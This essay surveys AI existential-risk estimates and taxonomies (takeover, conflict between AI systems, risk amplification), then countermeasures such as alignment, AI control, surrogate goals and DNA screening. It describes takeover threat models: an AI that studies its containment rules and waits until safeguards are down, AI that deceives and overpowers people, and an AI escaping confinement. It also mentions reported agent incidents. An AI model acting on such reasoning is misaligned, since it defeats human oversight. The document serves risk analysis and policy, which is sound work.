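In a single interview, Christiano gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and up to a 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*). Readers who saw only one number could easily have thought him moderately or extremely pessimistic, depending on which it was. He also warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next, so the exact figures matter much less than what each one includes. His 2026 estimate of 15% covers only loss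 of control, and only over three years, so it can't be compared with the 46%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a much narrower definition. Its model branches first on whether transformative AI (AI that greatly speeds up economic growth) arrives, then on whether it takes over, and then on whether its goals conflict with humanity's. The model sets existential risk from AI to zero in every branch without a takeover. Only Christiano's 22% could count in such a model, and the other 24 points would be excluded by definition.

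Lists of people's "p(doom)", their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, often mix different definitions of that catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, though it notes that Amodei's figure includes intentional misuse. Amodei was estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), and a disaster from which people eventually recovered might qualify.

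Estimates also differ in the time periods they cover and the conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such conditions can change an estimate substantially. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and at 15% given the efforts he expected.

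### Whether AI is a separate source of risk

In *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Angela Kellett argues that AI mainly "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist", rather than adding a new category of risk. She bases this on an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. The project brought together experts on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber operations and military uses of AI.

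The word "simply" matters because it leaves room for a new category as well. The project's design also made amplification the most likely finding. Experts who study the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons or biology will find ways AI affects those fields, but are less likely to come across an AI system that seeks power for itself.

The opposing view is that takeover is different because the AI system is itself the adversary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describing systems that would deceive and overpower people whenever their aims required it. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might study the rules meant to contain it and wait for a gap in them.

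Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous facility has two safeguards, and each fails on one day in 100, independently of the other. Both then fail together on one day in 10,000. If an accident happens once in ten years, on a random day, there is a 0.01% chance that nothing stops it. An adversary who can tell when both safeguards are down, and can wait ten years for such a day, has about a 31% chance of getting one. The same safeguards therefore give much less protection against someone who chooses when to act.

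Human terrorists and hostile governments can wait too, but they depend on other people, who might refuse orders or talk to the police. AI systems that could maintain themselves would not have this weakness, and they might also be running the safeguards.

Kellett's position is still partly right about takeover. On Christiano's account, AI systems succeed in taking over because people have already deployed them everywhere, so takeover depends on ordinary decisions by companies and armies, and on the rivalry that rushes those decisions. Many of the conditions that let a takeover succeed would therefore be familiar, even though the motive would be new.

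Forecasters disagree about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert estimated that, if AI progresses rapidly, there is a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded war, pandemics and similar threats as substantial dangers in their own right.

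Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the same event. If an AI system misreads a radar signal and a nuclear war follows, one expert may record an AI catastrophe and another a nuclear one. The entanglement argument, taken to its limit, would make every catastrophe an AI catastrophe, so AI's share would be 100% even if AI had barely contributed. A better measure of AI's contribution is how much lower the risk would be without it. Removing AI would eliminate the whole risk of an AI takeover, but only the part of the nuclear risk that AI had added.

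The evidence for Kellett's view is strongest for smaller disasters. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Neither requires an AI system with aims of its own. Extinction is much harder to cause by accident, because some people would probably survive almost any disaster if nobody pursued them afterward. An adversary that kept looking for survivors would make survival much less likely, so takeover is likely to make up a larger share of existential risk than of the disasters people see first.

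## How other frameworks divide the same risks

The division into takeover, conflict between AI systems and risk amplification sorts catastrophes mostly by how they unfold. Other researchers sort the same dangers by what causes them, who is accountable, when they arise, or several of these at once, and governments have drawn up their own lists. Each classification makes some dangers easier to overlook than others.

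### Dividing risks by cause

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI policy divided the risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which AI systems behave in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

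Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes the incentives people face and how existing incentives shape decisions about AI. They compare risky situations to avalanches, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. Some historians think Europe's railway timetables helped cause the First World War, because they forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly make nuclear war more likely by exposing hidden missiles, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

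Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure as a way of looking at any risk, including misuse and accidents, but later frameworks made it a separate category. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that such a category would have vague boundaries, since nearly every disaster has some structural causes.

Google DeepMind's framework has four areas, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define as follows.

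- **Misuse.** A user deliberately tells an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment.** An AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes.** An AI system causes harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm comes from the interactions of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

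Each area calls for a different kind of prevention. A developer tries to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile users. To guard against misalignment, it has to treat its own system as a possible adversary. Ordinary testing works well against mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create alone, so Shah and colleagues leave these risks out of their paper's scope. They also leave out mistakes, which they consider much less likely to cause severe harm.

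"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and says that these areas overlap and don't cover everything. One important gap is the case where the chief executive of an AI company uses obedient AI systems to seize power, which is among the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that the developer did not intend, but here the head of the developer intends it. It isn't a mistake, because the systems understand what they are doing, and it isn't a structural risk, because a different decision by one person would have prevented it. A broader definition of misuse could include the case, but the plotter's own company controls most protections against misuse, such as monitoring users and restricting access.

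*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides risks into three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy. "Malfunction" describes a takeover poorly, because a system that hides its aims and gains power is pursuing its own purposes effectively. Grey and Segerie describe misaligned systems as working exactly as programmed while pursuing goals that conflict with what people wanted. The 2026 report covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, and omits subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition included.

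*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four categories: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks are accidents that become more likely when a company neglects safety, and the examples from other industries include Chernobyl and the *Challenger* disaster. This separate category is useful because it leads to practical proposals, such as audits and several layers of defence, that are easy to overlook when people think only of malicious users and rogue AIs.

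The boundaries are less satisfactory because the categories overlap. A race that ends with a rogue system belongs in two of them, and someone who deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent counts as a malicious user even though the result is a rogue AI. Grey and Segerie avoid part of the problem by using three categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) and listing competition, accidents and corporate indifference separately as "risk amplifiers" that worsen all three. This term can be confused with risk amplification in the division into takeover, conflict and risk amplification. Grey and Segerie's amplifiers are conditions that make AI more dangerous, whereas in risk amplification AI makes other dangers worse.

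### Dividing risks by accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a fault tree, a method from safety engineering that starts with a disaster to be avoided and repeatedly divides its possible causes, using questions whose answers cover every case. Its questions are whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

The tree produces six types. The first, diffusion of responsibility, covers cases where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. The next three cover cases where one institution is responsible: the effects may be bigger than it expected, they may be worse than it expected, or it may have been indifferent to the harm. The last two are deliberate use as a weapon, by criminals and by states.

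Critch and Russell illustrate diffusion of responsibility with a story they call the production web. Companies give their managers AI assistants, which turn out to be able to do nearly all of the managers' work. Fully automated companies make deals faster and sell more cheaply, so the others copy them or fail. Automated mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies come to supply each other with everything they need, until together they could run without people. For years this makes people richer, but the companies' goals only roughly matched what human business leaders wanted, and as the companies stop needing people, less of what they do benefits anyone. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for food and power and can't shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short.

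The story is much like gradual disempowerment, but it adds a reason why inspecting companies one at a time could fail. Each company might look like a successful business, and the danger would be visible only in how the companies trade with each other. Critch and Russell therefore call for institutions that can monitor the automated economy as a whole and judge whether people could still shut it down.

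They also point out that a taxonomy can easily be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a taxonomy is worthwhile only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Their own tree does this well for the production web. It is less helpful for comparing catastrophes, because it puts the 2010 Flash Crash and the end of humanity in the same type, while an engineered pandemic could be in any of several types depending on whether criminals, a state or a careless laboratory released the pathogen.

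### Dividing risks by stage

Stephen Clare proposed a simpler model in 2024, which Arda summarises. It follows an AI system through training, deployment and diffusion into society. Training can produce misaligned systems, deployment gives people the chance to misuse AI, and diffusion creates systemic risks. Competitive pressure increases the risk at every stage.

This model is easy to remember and suggests when to act. A developer can look for misalignment before it releases a system, but by the diffusion stage other companies and governments make most decisions. Arda criticizes the model for making the risks seem to arrive in sequence. Terrorists might misuse a fairly weak system years before anyone trains one that could take over the world.

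Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts risks in a grid by the AI's stage of development and by who acts. The rows run from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to mature AI that controls the Earth or more. The columns include human error, terrorism, people who take reckless risks for profit, several kinds of misaligned AI, and interactions among many agents. For example, the grid lists AI in dangerous biotechnology under narrow AI and terrorism, and a cold war between two AI systems under mature AI and interactions among agents.

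A grid helps to find gaps because an empty cell makes people ask what could go there. Turchin and Denkenberger say theirs drew attention to several neglected scenarios, including one in which a confined AI system causes a catastrophe in order to escape and another in which an AI system that already runs the world breaks down. Most of the cells are still empty, though, and an empty cell could mean either that a scenario is impossible or that nobody has thought of it. The grid's only war between AI systems is in the row for mature AI. If Clifton is right that AI systems may be able to fight long before they can inspect each other or make trustworthy promises, the row for young AI should include one too.

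### Describing a risk in several ways at once

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of trying to find one best set of categories.

| Dimension | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone meant to cause harm |
| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something people don't want, or fails at something they do want |
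| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm |
| Polarity | Whether one agent is involved or several |
| Linearity | Whether there is a simple chain of causes, or feedback and cascading failures |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those directly involved or spills over onto others |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect, as political instability might follow mass unemployment |

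The dimensions are meant to help people choose countermeasures. For example, a developer can check who its customers are if the harm is deliberate, and someone needs to map how agents interact if there are several. Chin examines six of the 192 possible combinations of answers, each matching a commonly discussed risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The dimensions could easily describe a war between AI systems, but Chin's six cases don't include one.

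*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from existing frameworks in 74 documents and sorts them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains.

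The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and described 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages reflect how often people list a kind of risk, which may have little to do with how likely it is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository has no information about likelihood, severity or how the risks affect each other.

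Slattery's team adapted their causal taxonomy from an older one by Yampolskiy. Critch and Russell had criticised the older taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share a single intention, when several systems built for different purposes may cause harm together. Slattery's team added an "other" option to each question. On the question of whether a human or an AI caused the risk, they classified about a fifth of the risks as "other", because the source was unclear or the harm came from humans and AI together.

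### Lists in law and policy

Regulators need a list of risks that companies can act on. According to Chin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code also lists features to consider when choosing risks, including the size and speed of the effects, whether they could cascade, and how hard they would be to reverse. Of these features, irreversibility is closest to the idea of existential risk.

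A Chinese framework separates dangers inside the technology, such as flaws in models or data, from dangers in its use, including effects on people's beliefs. An American one describes the qualities of trustworthy AI rather than listing particular risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers agree on three kinds of threat: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Some AI laws also define serious incidents partly by size, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as Casper's pre-mortem. Size thresholds can cover disasters that nobody predicted, but they give companies little guidance on where to look for them.

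The same term can mean different things in these lists. "Systemic risk" in the European code includes loss of control and cyberattacks. In the international report, loss of control is classified as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use, while systemic risks are the effects on jobs and autonomy. Slattery and colleagues compare this to a problem in psychology, where researchers use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. If a company says it has "addressed systemic risks", readers need to know which list it used.

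### Where takeover, conflict and amplification appear

The table shows where each framework would put the three categories. "None" means that the framework has no category or listed risk for it.

| Framework | Takeover | Conflict between AI systems | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident or misuse, without an example | Structure, without an example | Misuse, structure |
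| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | Structural risks | Misuse, structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunctions (loss of control) | None | Malicious use |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs, malicious use | AI race (automated warfare) | Malicious use, AI race |
| Grey and Segerie | Misalignment, systemic risks | No clear category | Misuse |
| Critch and Russell | Several types, including diffusion of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | Use as a weapon by criminals or states |
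| Stephen Clare | Training, deployment | Diffusion (very fast wars) | Deployment |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Several columns for misaligned AI | Interaction of agents | Terrorism with narrow AI |
| Chin | Sudden or gradual loss of control | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, geopolitical conflict |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI pursuing its own goals, concentration of power | Multi-agent risks | Weapons and cyberattacks, competition |
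| EU code of practice | Loss of control | None | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |

Every framework has a place for takeover and amplification, but three have none for conflict between AI systems, as the empty cells in the table show. Grey and Segerie mention risks from interacting AI systems mainly as an example of what is hard to classify, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss rivalry between states but not between AI systems. Four other frameworks can fit conflict into a wider category. Only Turchin and Denkenberger's grid and the MIT repository name it, and the repository groups it with collusion and cascading failures.

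Broader categories often don't separate risks by mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that accidents in automated warfare could escalate before people can intervene. Better warning systems and slower decisions might prevent that, but they would do little to prevent a conflict between two AI systems that have each committed to demands the other will not meet. Such a conflict may not count as structural under Shah and colleagues' definition, because making either system more flexible could have prevented it.

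Eleven frameworks are a small, non-random sample, so the MIT repository is better evidence. Multi-agent risks appeared in 7% of its 74 documents, or about five, whereas more than three-quarters covered the broad area of AI safety failures. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in its single most relevant subdomain, so they may have counted some wars between automated armies under weapons. The 7% therefore reflects how rarely frameworks treat multi-agent risks as a separate subject, and some may mention them under other headings.

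One likely reason is that many frameworks help a single developer decide what to test before releasing a model. A laboratory can check whether its model gives advice about pathogens, but it can't easily check how the model would bargain with a rival's model that doesn't exist yet. Clarke gave conflict its own branch, although only for s-risks, and Hammond and colleagues gave it a whole report. The three-part division is unusual in treating conflict as equal to takeover and risk amplification. This is an advantage if conflict is a serious danger, but a distortion if the danger turns out to be small.

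The three-part division has gaps too. It has no category for organisational risks or mistakes, so someone using it alone could study takeover for years without asking whether AI companies have a good safety culture. It also gives little guidance on who should act. DeepMind's areas are better for a developer planning its defences, and Critch and Russell's types for a lawmaker deciding whom to hold responsible.

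### Whether two readers would agree

A framework is more useful if different people would put the same case in the same category. The Uber crash is a good test because two of the frameworks discuss it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show how competition and career pressure cause harm. Turchin and Denkenberger list it as human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. They also say that prevention should concentrate on the car's ability to recognise pedestrians, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the car had detected the victim in time.

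The driver, the software and the incentives all played a part, so the disagreement is about which mattered most. Turchin and Denkenberger hold that most accidents have one main contributor and that most prevention effort should target it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the chain of causes is usually much longer. If a framework sorts by main cause, readers who disagree about which cause that is will classify the same accident differently, even if they agree on every fact.

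The word "accident" is similarly ambiguous. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader explained the complaint: a catastrophe caused by negligence is not an accident, even if nobody intended it. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. If a company caused a catastrophe by knowingly skipping safety tests to keep up with its rivals, the catastrophe could therefore be classified as an accident, a structural failure or something in between.

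Using more dimensions doesn't remove the problem. In the discussion, Chin codes gradual loss of control as "variable" on both competency and order, but in the summary table, as coming from competent AI and having direct effects. Chin also codes weapons of mass destruction as harming mainly those directly involved. Many readers would probably choose the opposite, since most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making the pathogen.

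Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent readers would sort risks the same way using their taxonomies, and they recommend such a test. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. They report that two reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 articles in a trial, and on all the papers they both read in full, but those reviewers were deciding which documents to include in the repository, not how to sort the risks.

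A proper test would also need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two readers sort 100 scenarios into the three categories, and each puts 80 under takeover, 10 under conflict and 10 under amplification. They agree on 72. If each had assigned the categories at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 66, since 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

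κ = (0.72 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 72% agreement would be a poor result here. Using only clear cases would produce a much higher score without showing that the categories work. The scenarios would have to include hard cases, such as an AI system that starts a pandemic to seize power, or an army's AI that provokes a war its generals then choose to fight.

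## What each category asks of research and policy

People who may never agree on whether a catastrophe that began with a reckless AI race and ended with a pathogen counts as takeover or risk amplification can still agree on where someone could have stopped it. The company could have finished its safety tests, outsiders could have inspected the system, or a laboratory supplier could have refused an order. Most measures act on only one of these steps, and different people control each step.

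### Stopping a takeover by AI systems

Alignment research comes earliest, while developers are still training a system, and aims to give it the goals they intend. Funding for it has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes this as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Other parts of the field are tiny. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, the first round of a fund for research on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

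Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings instead of its answers. It would help most against a system that behaves well only during tests, since the tests could not expose it. Researchers can already identify some of the concepts a model represents, but they are far from being able to show that it has no hidden goal.

Evaluations come later, before a company releases a system or starts relying on it internally. The attack on Hugging Face began inside an evaluation, so evaluators now also have to contain the systems they test. Researchers working on AI control assume that alignment may have failed and look for ways to limit the damage, such as having a weaker, trusted system pass suspicious actions to a person. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which pioneered this work.

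A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular next step. A regulator that required one before a training run could continue would be acting before the dangerous system existed. OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, according to the Harvard Gazette. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A legal requirement would move that judgement from OpenAI to someone with less to gain from approval.

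Outside evaluators who work inside a company could see training runs and internal uses that a test of the finished product would miss. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). How much the promise matters depends on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's permission, and whether anyone has to act on them. The investigators of the July attack had six days and a narrow scope.

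Rival companies could also inspect each other. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI laboratories, covering risks such as leaks and escapes from test environments. Rivals have the expertise to do this, but they also want each other's secrets, which is presumably why the fund requires independent supervision.

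### Stopping a takeover by people

None of this prevents a coup by people whose AI systems obey them perfectly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists measures that act at other points.

Some measures concern the orders an AI system will accept. Developers can train systems to follow the law, and can test the documents that set out how their models should behave for gaps that a would-be dictator could use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents. Publication would let outsiders notice the flaw in the earlier example of the robot army, whose instructions named both the law and the head of state without settling which came first. Publication would not reveal a secret loyalty, because nobody would write one down. Only audits of the model itself, and security that stops insiders from tampering with its training, address this risk.

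Other measures concern who has access to the strongest systems. When general release would be unsafe, companies could share access with several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors. Contracts between laboratories and governments could prevent any one party from gaining too much influence. Legal protection for whistleblowers works while a plot is under way, but it depends on employees noticing the plot, so it would not help at a company that has replaced its staff with AI.

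80,000 Hours says this thinking is at a very early stage and nobody knows how much of the problem the whole list would solve. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post by the profile's author, reports that specialists also disagree about the problem, with some worrying mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. She says people often work on measures that help with only one threat, such as sudden seizures of power or gradual disempowerment, and she wishes she knew which matters more.

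### Keeping people necessary

Gradual disempowerment can involve falling wages, which audits for secret loyalties don't address. To prevent it, legislatures would have to act while governments and companies still depend on people. One option is to reserve certain roles for humans by law, such as judges, police commanders and the officials who approve the use of force. A reserved role protects people only if the person holding it can refuse. An official who has to sign 1,000 AI-drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, and will in practice approve nearly all of them.

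Governments could also watch for the end of the dependence, for instance by tracking how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages and how much from AI companies. That would warn them of the problem but not solve it. Countermeasures against this danger are the least developed of any covered here. Most of 80,000 Hours' list concerns control over AI systems, not the value of human work, and the group that described gradual disempowerment in 2025 knew of no concrete and plausible plan against it.

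### Surrogate goals

Hammond and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that developers mostly build and test AI systems in isolation, though the systems will increasingly interact. They recommend testing several systems together. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have also begun to design agents whose disputes would do less harm.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an AI agent so that threats against the agent target something harmless. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking him unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes her money and Bob's business suffers. Bob could tell his agent beforehand to care about Alice burning $100 exactly as much as about her spending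 $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, which is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the adverts would do $500 of damage and the agent gives in to 60% of threats (both numbers are invented). Threats about adverts then cost Bob an average of $200 each in damage, while threats to burn money cause him none. Alice fares the same either way, with a 60% chance of getting her way and a 40% chance of losing $100. She would have reason to resist if Bob's agent never gave in to anyone, but she has no reason to resist this arrangement. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is, as he would before offering Alice money to leave him alone.

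The weakness is that Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats about adverts, but an opponent who didn't notice the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent and might carry out more threats. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money.

In April 2026 the researchers reported how well language models adopted such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model responded to both in the same way. Describing the goal in the model's instructions worked badly. Training the model on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.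 The procedure uses a fresh conversation because a model may be less likely to give in if the earlier text shows that the threat is harmless, and the threat to burn money would no longer be a good substitute. A fourth method added special training for the rewriting step.

The new goal also has to leave the agent's behavior unchanged when nobody is making a threat. For example, a badly designed agent might waste resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, the rewriting procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for training on examples. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by late 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. A real target might respond to hostile adverts by running its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response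 to burned money would be.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that guarantees this however the parties would otherwise have behaved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with a version of the game of chicken.

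| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, one swerves | 5 for the one who dares, 1 for the other | 5 for the one who dares, 3 for the other |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The players could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But a player who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and refuses the coin toss. A player who isn't confident still has a reason to claim to be.

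In the replacement game, the players commit beforehand to act on the result, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and they reveal the notes together. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which is worth −2 to each on average. For any other pair of notes, the second player concedes, which leaves the first player with 8 and the second with nothing, and they divide the 8 according to the notes. The second player would never choose to concede without this commitment.

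Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. Because the same rule applies to all of a player's payoffs, it doesn't change which gambles are worth taking. Each player should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game, and the players never have to agree on who would have won. In both games, for example, if each player dares at random one time in six, neither can gain by changing strategy.

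Making crashes milder would not have worked on its own. If each player lost 2 in a crash instead of 9 and nothing else changed, daring would be less risky, and in the same kind of equilibrium each player would dare 40% of the time. Their average payoff would fall from about 2.7 to 2.2, whereas the replacement game raises it to about 3.8. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation, which has to deal with this problem. Each side hands its decision to a program, and if the programs would clash, they switch to an outcome that is better for both sides. Two systems that had committed to demanding 65 and 40 of the same 100 units could accept a 60–40 split instead of a fight that would give them 50 and 30. Their designers would still have to check that the better fallback didn't encourage larger demands.

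The theory is well ahead of practice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. They also found that if the players can sell a contract on the result to an outsider as well, such improvements exist in nearly every game whose total payoff isn't fixed. These results assume that the parties can make binding joint commitments and will treat the replacement game exactly like the original, and rival armies in a crisis might do neither.

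### Identifying agents and deciding who pays

Governments and standards bodies could require every AI agent to carry an identifier linking it to a responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. This would help deter threats, because others could trace them and retaliate, and it would help investigators establish whose system did what after a conflict. An operator with bad intentions would ignore the rule, so it would work only if other systems refused to deal with unidentified agents.

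Liability rules would determine who pays when several systems cause harm together. Suppose the AI purchasing agents of two hospital chains bid against each other for a scarce medicine until smaller hospitals can't afford it. Each agent did what its owner wanted, and neither would have caused the shortage alone. Hammond and colleagues include liability for such cases and infrastructure for AI agents among the tasks for governance, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends mapping how agents interact. These were proposals as of 2025. Liability also works better for small conflicts than for existential ones, since nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

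### Reducing amplification

The earliest place to stop an AI-assisted pathogen is the AI model. Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette that a company that controls all access to its model can remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about biohazards. The best refusal training usually takes more than a million hours of processor time to search automatically for weaknesses and correct them. Casper considers these safeguards quite strong together, though not perfect. They also make the model less useful, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology too. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable safeguards.

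DNA orders can be screened after a pathogen is designed but before laboratory work begins. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. Screening doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, if any, so it is useful when a model's own safeguards fail. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't, so governments would have to require it of all suppliers.

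The governments that own nuclear weapons control the decisive step in this risk. Several have promised that humans will make the final decision to use them, but those promises don't cover the AI advice that informs the decision. Since the models in Jensen's experiment often contradicted themselves, a government could at least require an AI advisory system to answer each question several times and show officials where its answers differ.

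Governments can use a channel for reporting AI incidents to prevent retaliation after something has gone wrong. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might reasonably take it for a state attack, and Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it wasn't one. The United States announced such a channel with China on 25 September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel only helps if the other side believes the message, and a government that had ordered an attack would also have reason to call it an accident.

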